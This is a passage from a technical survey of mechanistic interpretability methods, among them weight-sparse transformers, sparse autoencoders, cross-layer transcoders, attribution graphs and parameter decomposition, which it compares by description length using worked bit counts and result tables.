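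### Testing whether two models share an interpretation

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* introduces a test of whether two models use the same algorithm on a task, without anyone having to state it. The test makes variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of another variant of the same model than to those of the other model. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear map can turn one into the other.

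The resulting score, called congruity, is 0 if variants of the same model are always more similar to each other than to variants of the other model. The score is 1 if they are more similar only half of the time, which makes the two models indistinguishable by this measure.

The paper tests its congruity score on transformers that determine whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It uses six hand-written algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

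On the indirect-object task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. According to the paper, interpreting Pythia-160M would be enough to understand how Pythia-2.8B, which has over 17 times as many weights, does this task.

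An explanation that applies to several models needs to be written only once, so the description length per model falls. But the test still requires a circuit for each model to identify which components it can alter, and the explanation has to specify where each step takes place. The earlier studies found that larger Pythia models used more components for the same algorithm, so the diagram grows with the model.

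### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the network instead of looking for better ways to describe it. At OpenAI, they trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept during the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few connections.

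They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss below a fixed target, usually 0.15. A node can be a neuron, a channel (one number) in an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one of the numbers the model keeps for each token. The method gives every node an on-off switch and adjusts the switches by gradient descent to reduce both the loss and the number of nodes left on. Nodes that are off are fixed at their average activation over the training data.

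The switches are the same for every prompt, so each circuit is a global description for its task, whereas an attribution graph usually describes one prompt. Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models with the same loss on the training distribution. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

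The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP has one neuron that detects opening quotation marks, single or double, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

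Unlike the indirect-object diagram, this description can include the weights. Each edge takes 30 bits for its weight's position and 16 for the value, so the 9 edges take 414 bits. Adding a 16-bit constant for each node to account for the ablated inputs brings the total to about 600 bits, not counting the normalization steps and the architecture. The indirect-object circuit needs 82 million bits for its heads' weights alone.

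The 600 bits cover only this task. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the model, and the other 32 may matter for other text. Gao and colleagues found that some but not all of the nodes kept the same meaning across the whole training distribution.

More complex tasks have less tidy circuits. One model determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The simplified diagram of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its components have about 1,500 edges to the rest of the model. The explanation still led to the correct prediction that the model closes too few brackets in a very long list, because the average becomes too small. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

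### The cost of sparsity

Making a model of fixed size sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a challenge. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

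A sparse model does not necessarily take much less space to store, either. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits for its position and another 16 for its value. A model with 10 million nonzero weights then takes about 270 million bits, the same as a dense model with 17 million weights. Gao and colleagues also add a dense table to the model, with an entry for every pair of tokens, so that the sparse weights do not have to store how often one token follows another. The table is easy to understand, but any complete description has to include it.

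Small circuits may also be easy to read without showing how the model works. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results on models trained on simple stories, but presents evidence that the pruned circuits are unfaithful to the model's computation. Pruning can select any small set of nodes that solves the task when everything else is frozen, and the intact model may solve it differently. Gao and colleagues say that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence would require a more demanding test.

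In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study when each individual weight matters, rather than choosing tasks. They set a weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short Python function that identifies such places. To test the function, they restore the weight only at the places the function identifies, and then only in the rest of the text. A function is good if restoring the weight recovers at least 75% of the lost performance at the identified places and at most 25% elsewhere, and if those places make up no more than half of the text.

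In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had descriptions that reliably passed on new text. The share was 9.6% in a sparse model by Drori, 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Individual weights are therefore much easier to interpret in the sparse models, though most still had no reliable description.

These descriptions are longer than the weights they describe. One function, which checks whether the previous token is a quotation mark and the current one consists of letters, takes 46 characters, or 368 bits, while the weight and its position take about 27 bits. The function specifies when the weight matters but not the weight's value, so it could not replace the weight. The descriptions would save space only if one function applied to many weights.

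### Whether dense models contain the same circuits

Like the Transformer Programs, sparse models have short descriptions because of how they were trained, so they don't show that a dense network of equal ability has a short description too. When Gao and colleagues pruned dense models in the same way, the circuits were 16 times larger than those in the sparse models. The dense models' mechanisms may be more complicated, or individual neurons and channels may be poor units for describing them.

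Removing weights after training may not have the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned image transformers and extracted the circuit behind the decision for each class of image. These circuits contained far fewer weights than the dense model's circuits, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. They had no fewer nodes, and the circuits for different classes shared as many nodes as before.

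Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. They trained hybrids, in which one model runs the early layers and the other runs the rest, to match the dense model's predictions. If this works, a circuit in the sparse model can explain the dense one.

In one test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another test, they altered a signal that distinguishes "while True", which a colon should follow, from "return True". The dense model became more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker. Both tests used four-layer dense models, and Gao and colleagues call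 the results preliminary.

The results and the shared mistake with long lists suggest that the dense model represents some of the same information as the sparse one. They do not yet show that the dense model processes this information through the same few connections. A description of the dense model in terms of the sparse one would also have to include the bridges. Before each attention block and each MLP, the bridges have a matrix in each direction, with an entry for every pairing of a channel in one model with a channel in the other. They could take far more bits than a single small circuit, and the extra bits would be worthwhile only if the same bridges helped to explain many behaviours.

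## Learned dictionaries of features

When a dense model's neurons are hard to describe, researchers can learn a dictionary of features for its activations instead of retraining the model with fewer connections. Only a few features are active on any one input, so the description of that input is short. But the dictionary can have many times more parameters than the model.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

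A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses such a dictionary to rebuild a list of activations x, such as the 768 numbers that GPT-2 small keeps for a token at one of its layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a set of dictionaries that Google published, write this as two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step computes a strength for every feature, and σ sets strengths below a threshold to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, here a list of 768 numbers. The second step multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds the results. Training reduces the difference between x̂ and x, with a penalty on the number of active features. The dictionary has many more features than x has numbers.

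A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input. It can therefore stand in for the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE only re-expresses the result of a computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a transcoder as a wider MLP layer in which few neurons are active. It reports that, on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion weights, transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. Transcoders suit circuit analysis because their features affect one another linearly once the attention patterns are held fixed.

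### The cost of naming features

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the minimum description length principle to SAEs. A sender has a network's activations and wants a receiver to rebuild them within a fixed tolerance. The sender transmits the dictionary once, and then for each token the active features and their strengths. The cost per token is at most about

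L₀(B + log₂ D)

bits, where L₀ is the number of active features, B the bits for each strength and D the number of features in the dictionary.

One published sparse autoencoder (SAE) for GPT-2 small has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on a token. Each active feature takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its strength, so the code for a token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits, nearly four times as many.

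The two messages do not contain the same information, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because this SAE reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations. If the errors follow a bell curve and are spread evenly, knowing the reconstruction saves only 1.9 bits per number. Sending the corrections would then take about 3,900 bits per token, bringing the total to 5,300, which is 1% less than sending the activations directly. Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from leaving out the last 7% of the variance. Whether that matters depends on how much error the researcher tolerates. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the researcher to set this tolerance using either the reconstruction error or the rise in the model's loss when the reconstructions replace its activations.

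A receiver who already has GPT-2 can recompute the activations from the text, which takes at most 15.6 bits per token to send. The SAE's code is longer, but it describes the activations in terms that people may be able to understand.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also require what they call independent additivity, meaning that explaining several features together must amount to explaining each one separately. The words "big", "blue" and "bouncy" work this way when they describe a ball. If the meaning of each feature depended on which others were active, nobody could learn what the features mean, because a dictionary of 25,000 features has 312 million pairs. An SAE meets the requirement at the level of activations because its decoder adds directions, but an ordinary compression program doesn't meet it, even if its output is shorter.

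A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active features for the same error, but each one takes more bits to identify. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary adds one bit per active feature, so the code gets shorter only if at least three of the 65 active features become unnecessary.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this trade-off by training SAEs of different widths on MNIST's handwritten digits and comparing SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries needed many active features per image, and these features looked like small fragments or points. In very wide dictionaries, the features looked like whole digits from the dataset, and specifying which ones were active took up most of the code. An intermediate width gave the shortest code, with features that looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits. This is encouraging, but these SAEs compressed images rather than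 a network's activations, and the researchers judged strokes to be more interpretable by looking at them. We can't infer from this result how large a dictionary for a language model should be.

### One feature for every example

The formula for description length per token leaves out the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that the dictionary's length stays constant as the data grow, so with enough data the codes make up most of the total length. This argument doesn't hold if the dictionary grows with the data.

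Suppose a dictionary has a separate feature for each of a million tokens, and each feature's direction is simply the activations for that token. Every token then has exactly one active feature, always with the same strength, and 20 bits are enough to name it. No description of a single input could be much sparser. But the dictionary now contains a copy of all the data:

| Description of a million tokens | Bits per token | Bits for the dictionary | Total bits |
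|---|---|---|---|
| Activations sent directly | 5,376 | 0 | 5.38 billion |
| SAE with 25,000 features | 1,405 | 134 million | 1.54 billion |
| SAE with 25,000 features, plus corrections | 5,308 | 134 million | 5.44 billion |
| One feature per token | 20 | 5.38 billion | 5.40 billion |

All numbers in the table, including those in the dictionaries, have 7 bits. The dictionary with one feature per token has by far the shortest codes, but the dictionary and codes together are slightly longer than the activations they describe, however much data is added. Like Bushnaq and colleagues' lookup table, this dictionary is also useless for new text, whereas the 25,000 features can combine in ways that did not occur in training.

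The SAE gives a clearly shorter description only if its errors don't matter. When corrections for those errors are included, it takes about two million tokens for the small saving per token to offset the length of the dictionary.

Ayonrinde and colleagues discuss a more extreme dictionary, with a feature for each of the roughly 10⁶⁰² possible sequences of 128 tokens. Naming one sequence takes 1,999 bits. They put the total at 13,993 bits per token, which is 7 times 1,999, but their formula adds the 7 bits for the feature's strength, which gives 2,006. The corrected figure is still more than 1,405, so they can reject this dictionary by the length of its codes. Code length alone doesn't rule out a dictionary of only the examples that occur in the data, so to reject that one they have to count the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself.

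### Feature splitting

A larger SAE often has several narrow features where a smaller one trained on the same activations has a single broader feature. This is called feature splitting, and it starts long before a dictionary has one feature per example. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. They think that many splits waste space in the dictionary, but they don't object to a split that introduces a new concept.

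The penalty on active features encourages feature splitting. Suppose 10% of texts are in French, 10% are recipes, and 1% are both. Two features, "French" and "recipe", can describe these texts, with an average of 0.2 features active per text. Adding a third feature for French recipes, and restricting the other two to the remaining cases, lowers the average to 0.19. An SAE that minimises this average would use three features, however small the overlap.

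Description length does not always favour the split. Stating whether something with probability p is present takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The two features take 2H(0.1) = 0.938 bits per text, and the three take 2H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954. If 9% of texts were French recipes instead of 1%, the three features would take only 0.598 bits, and the split would be worthwhile. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore propose description length as a test of which splits to keep. The example counts only the codes, and a longer dictionary would count further against the third feature.

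They also suggest arranging features in trees, so that the code specifies whether "bird" is active only when "animal" is. This code is never longer than one with separate features for birds and other animals, but it may be only slightly shorter. If a tenth of texts mention an animal and half of those mention a bird, the tree takes 0.569 bits per text and the separate features take 0.573.

Some splitting may occur because a single direction is the wrong unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks that switch on together, so that a block can represent a concept with several dimensions, such as the orientation of a curve. On artificial data made from known shapes such as circles and spheres, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, while an ordinary SAE scattered each shape over many features and recovered about 53%. On DINOv3,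 an image model, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, even counting the dictionary and the residual. The concepts typically had two to four dimensions. In a dictionary of 16,384 directions, naming four directions takes 56 bits, while naming one block of four takes 12.

### Replacing a model's MLPs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each of its features reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained dictionaries with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

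The largest dictionary for the research model had an average of 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. Naming these features takes about 2,700 bits by Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula, with 7 bits per strength. For Haiku, the average was 235 features, or about 7,500 bits, and the error was 21.7%.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a complete model that runs on its own. For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly difficult, because Ameisen and colleagues selected tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. But this is the most direct measure of how much behaviour the dictionary keeps across different inputs.

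To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement so that it matches the original exactly. They add an error term for each layer and token, equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the reconstruction, and freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the result behaves identically to the original only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

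The error terms are a large residual. Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, has 26 layers and keeps 2,304 numbers per token in each layer. At 16 bits per number, its error terms would take about 960,000 bits per token. After 43,000 tokens, they would take as much space as the model's weights.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use the corrected replacement to draw an attribution graph, which traces how the model arrived at one output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge is the source node's activation times a weight that is fixed for that prompt, and a feature's input is the sum of the strengths of its incoming edges.

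For "36+59=", the graph of Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. One group of features responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues inverted the features for the final 6 of "36", the model answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit, much as one would expect from the separate paths. They consider this consistent with the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found.

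The full graphs are too large to read, since even a short prompt's graph can have millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that least influence the output. It typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Describing a single prediction with a graph of 300 nodes and 20,000 edges takes about half a million bits, at 26 bits per edge for its endpoints and strength.

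Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens instead of error terms. For a prompt about an invented acronym, it fell as Ameisen and colleagues pruned more:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The published diagrams have only a handful of boxes because the researchers grouped similar features by hand and left out parts they considered necessary but uninteresting. They tested many of the remaining connections by changing features in the original model, but deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams explain. The scores in the table therefore do not apply to these diagrams.

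Feature splitting is one reason for the manual grouping. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. An account of a behaviour on one prompt may therefore include different features from an account of the same behaviour on another.

Some graphs leave out the explanation altogether. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows which information moved between tokens but not why. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it. On a scrambled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, an online note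 on the research, reports that only about 25% of prompts yield satisfying insight. That figure depends on a judgement of what is satisfying, but it suggests that the clear examples are not typical.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have since replicated and extended the method with researchers from five organisations. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents open software for training cross-layer transcoders. It reports a completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, and a replacement score of 0.8, which is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error terms. These are good scores, but they measure influence within single-prompt graphs, not how often the replacement model gives the right answer on its own.

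### The dictionary's own parameters

Each feature in an SAE has one list of weights for reading and one for writing. In a cross-layer transcoder, it needs a separate list for every layer it writes to. With F features spread evenly over L layers and d numbers per token, the total is about

F · d · (1 + (L + 1)/2).

Ameisen and colleagues do not give the number of weights in either of their models, so the sizes of their dictionaries and models can't be compared directly. They do estimate the computation needed to train dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models, whose sizes are public. For the smaller model, they assume 2 million features, which come to 67 billion parameters. Their computation estimate implies a similar number, about 63 billion.

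| Model | Weights | Dictionary | Parameters | Ratio to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | SAE for one layer, 25,000 features | 38 million | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | SAE for one layer, 1 million features | 2.4 billion | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | Cross-layer transcoder, 65,536 features per layer | 20 billion | 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | Cross-layer transcoder, 2 million features | 67 billion | 26 |
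| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 billion | Cross-layer transcoder, 5 million features | 403 billion | 44 |

The Llama dictionary comes from *CLT-Forge*, and the Gemma 3 dictionary is among the largest that McDougall and colleagues released for that model. The two Gemma 2 rows are the hypothetical runs. However, Hanna and Piotrowski have released a real cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B in *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*, with 98,000 features in the first layer. Those features alone have about 6 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model.

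Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the Gemma Scope 2 collection has over 1 trillion parameters in total. The models it covers have about 44 billion weights combined. A description of these models would need fewer parameters than the full collection, which contains many alternative dictionaries for the same layers.

Even if compressed to 2 bits per parameter, the dictionary for Gemma 2 9B would take over five times as much space as the model at 16 bits per weight. A cross-layer transcoder replaces only the MLPs, so a global description must also include the original attention heads and embeddings.

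### Shortcuts that the model does not take

Cross-layer features make graphs simpler by skipping steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. One path in the per-layer graph passed through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues consider this an advantage for readers, but warn that the model may carry out the repeated steps that the cross-layer graph skips.

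*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small Boolean model whose mechanism is known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same behaviour. Suppose A switches on B, and B switches on C. A cross-layer feature for A can produce the effects of all three, so only one feature has to be active. The usual penalty on active features can favour this change. But switching off B in the original model would also switch off C, which the shorter description would not predict.

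Ameisen and colleagues also found limits to the transcoder's faithfulness in the 18-layer model. When they made the same change to the original model and to its corrected replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each further layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports preliminary evidence that, in real language models, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Both kinds of transcoder consist of newly trained weights, whereas the parts that Bushnaq and colleagues compare with transcoders add up to the model's own weights.

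## Decomposing the weights into simple components

Another group of methods divides up a network's own weights, rather than training substitutes for parts of the network as transcoders do. These methods treat all the weights as one long vector and write it as a sum of vectors of the same length, called components. Each component is itself a possible setting of the network's weights.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, derive this approach from the minimum description length principle. They note that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long, and that its units mix unrelated jobs. They want a decomposition with three properties:

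- The components add up to the network's weights.
- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
- Each component is as simple as possible, meaning that it involves few layers and has low-rank matrices in them.

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in one component, which may be spread over many neurons and several layers. Removing that component should change the output on inputs that require this fact, and on no others.

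### Choosing components by their gradients

Braun and colleagues published the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. APD starts with a fixed number of components, each with as many entries as the network has weights, and trains them with three losses.

1. **Sum.** The first loss is the mean squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.
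2. **Few at a time.** For each input, the method calculates the gradient, which measures how the output would change if each weight changed slightly. From this it estimates how much the output depends on each component. It keeps the k components with the highest estimates, runs the network on their sum alone, and penalises any difference from the original output.
3. **Simplicity.** The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Training can't minimise a count directly, so APD raises each singular value to a power p between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. With p = ½, a matrix with two singular values of 1 has a penalty of 2, while a rank-one matrix of the same overall size has a penalty of only 1.19.

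The tests used small networks with known mechanisms. One of them, the toy model of superposition, squeezes a list of inputs x into fewer hidden numbers and then rebuilds it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

With five inputs and two hidden numbers, W has five columns, each with the two weights for one input. Most inputs are zero at any given time, and the column for a zero input has no effect. The right components are therefore the individual columns, and APD found them with a small error. It also found one component per function in a network that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and in a deeper version that spreads each function over several layers.

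The five columns contain the same ten weights as W, so splitting W into columns doesn't shorten the global description. But if only one input is nonzero, two of the ten weights are enough to describe what W does. Braun and colleagues explicitly aim to minimise the length of this second description, which covers only the components used on each input.

### Removing parts at random

Each APD component is as large as the full set of weights, so the method needs as much memory as many copies of the network. It also works only for a narrow range of settings, and the researcher has to guess in advance how many components an input needs. APD uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component, and these estimates can be wrong. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) describes these problems and proposes a method, SPD, that avoids them.

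SPD splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Each part reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. The number of parts can exceed the rank of the matrix. A mechanism that needs a rank above one, or several matrices, is split into several parts that someone has to group afterwards. This was easy in the toy models because the right groups were known.

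Instead of ranking parts by their gradients, SPD trains a small network for each part to predict its causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1. It then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r.

A part with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can be set anywhere from fully removed to fully present. Training penalises both changes in the network's output and high importances. It therefore favours giving a part a low importance whenever partly or completely removing it would barely change the output.

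SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models. It also succeeded on two harder models that were impractical to decompose with APD: a superposition model with an extra matrix in the middle, and a deeper version of the network that spreads its functions over several layers.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. The network had to find the earlier occurrence of a marker and output the token after it, which requires an induction head. Five of the six query, key and value matrices needed just one rank-one part each. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, of which it used about five at a time, probably because it has to convey which of 128 tokens to output.

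Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. The decomposition had 96 active parts, about 1% of the size of the model. Suppressing two parts specific to "Kobe Bryant" made the model much less likely to predict "basketball" but hardly affected its prediction of "golf". However, two sentences leave most of the network's weights unused, and training the decomposition can write new computation into them. Christensen and Smith reduced this risk by replacing only a random selection of layers at a time.

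### A lookup table disguised as components

The extreme case is the lookup table from the first section, which Bushnaq and colleagues describe in their 2026 work on language models. The made-up component θ_x for a training input x has an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. One further component contains whatever is left of the original weights:

θ_rest = θ − Σ θ_x,

and its importance is always 0. The components now add up exactly to the weights θ, yet they describe nothing about how the network works.

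Removing the unimportant components in arbitrary combinations would expose this, but removing them all at once, as APD does, would not. With 1,000 training inputs, a random test on one of them leaves the other 999 made-up components on at half strength on average, along with part of θ_rest. These components were not designed to be harmless on that input, so the output is almost certainly wrong. To pass the test, a component must have little effect on any input where its importance is 0.

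The test also counts parts that cancel each other out as important. If one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5.

The stricter requirement is meant to let per-input descriptions be combined into a description of a whole behaviour, and eventually of the whole network. Suppose the set of components S₁ is enough for input x₁ and S₂ is enough for x₂. Adding S₂ to S₁ doesn't harm the output on x₁, and likewise adding S₁ to S₂ doesn't harm the output on x₂, so the two sets together give the right output on both inputs.

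### Searching for the worst combination

Random removals test typical combinations of parts, but removing some combinations may do much more damage. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions without checking for these, a deliberate search found combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal made the output worse than random. They therefore added such a search to the training, in a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). An optimiser adjusts the numbers r to make the output as wrong as possible, while the decomposition is trained to withstand this. Training also still uses random removals.

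VPD also changes SPD by keeping a residual matrix Δ for each weight matrix, which is the difference between the original and the sum of the parts. The importance of Δ is always 0, so the network should work with or without it, and an extra penalty keeps its entries small.

The other change addresses a weakness of rank as a measure of simplicity. Two unrelated mechanisms that write along the same direction u add up to

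uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ,

which is still a single rank-one part. VPD discourages such mergers by penalising frequent use slightly more than proportionally. A fully important part that is used n times contributes n log₂(1 + n) to the penalty. One part used 1,000 times contributes 9,967, whereas two parts used 500 times each contribute 8,969 in total.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm with a description length argument. Rounding errors in a part do damage every time the network uses it, so frequently used parts need more precise numbers. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a part used 16 times as often needs two more bits per number. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely because it worked in experiments.

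### VPD on a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on text from the Pile, a public collection. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts and did not split the embeddings. After training, 9,972 parts were still in use, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) had an importance above 0 at any given token.

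How well the parts reproduce the model depends on which parts are on. The last column of the table gives the share of the original training computation that the model needed to reach the same loss as the parts.

| Parts switched on, without Δ | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
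| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Using only the 205 or so important parts at each token raises the loss by 0.23, so encoding text takes about a third of a bit more per token. The increase is modest, but it brings the loss back to its level after about an eighth of the model's training.

The model is much less robust to the worst combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original predictions and those of the model after an adversarial search of varying length:

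| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 vocabulary tokens equal probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. After 320 steps, the predictions are therefore far worse than uniform guessing, even though the search can weaken only parts that the method classifies as unimportant. So the decomposition does not fully meet the condition that is supposed to make per-input descriptions add up.

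Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, though. Many unused mechanisms contribute a little noise to each output, some of it positive and some negative. A search can remove all the parts with negative noise, leaving positive noise that adds up to a large error. The worst-case proofs by Gross and colleagues had the same difficulty with structureless noise. To make such selective removal harder, Bushnaq and colleagues required the search in the table to use the same removals for a whole batch of texts. They don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest basing the answer on which removals someone studying or editing the model would realistically make. They also think much higher robustness than theirs is achievable.

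### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs with them at once. With the usual training methods, for a given number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did. This was true whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP or the total number of weights in the active parts.

The comparison favours VPD because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on the output of each layer. When the transcoders also trained on the final output, VPD lost its advantage. The best of them raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. But the performance of those transcoders depended on their training conditions. Transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations already altered by earlier transcoders.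 VPD's results hardly changed between these conditions.

VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the number in the main run, and about 6,500 to 7,000 stayed in use each time. These counts use a different cut-off from the one that gave 9,972. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

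The parts that VPD finds are not unique. With different random seeds, the average cosine similarity between a rank-one part in one run and its closest match in another was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained parts. The features of ordinary per-layer transcoders, compared by a single vector each, scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many sets of components may be equally good. Méloux and colleagues similarly found many valid circuits for XOR.

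### A pronoun and a bracket

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To explain this, Bushnaq and colleagues looked in two ways for the smallest set of parts that would still produce "her".

The first way of choosing parts required only that they work with everything else removed. Six parts were enough, and gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. Four of them carry information about "princess" to the next token through the attention in layer 3. The other two detect the verb "lost" in the MLP of layer 2 and make a pronoun more likely. But an adversarial search over the supposedly unimportant parts lowered the probability of "her" below 0.0005.

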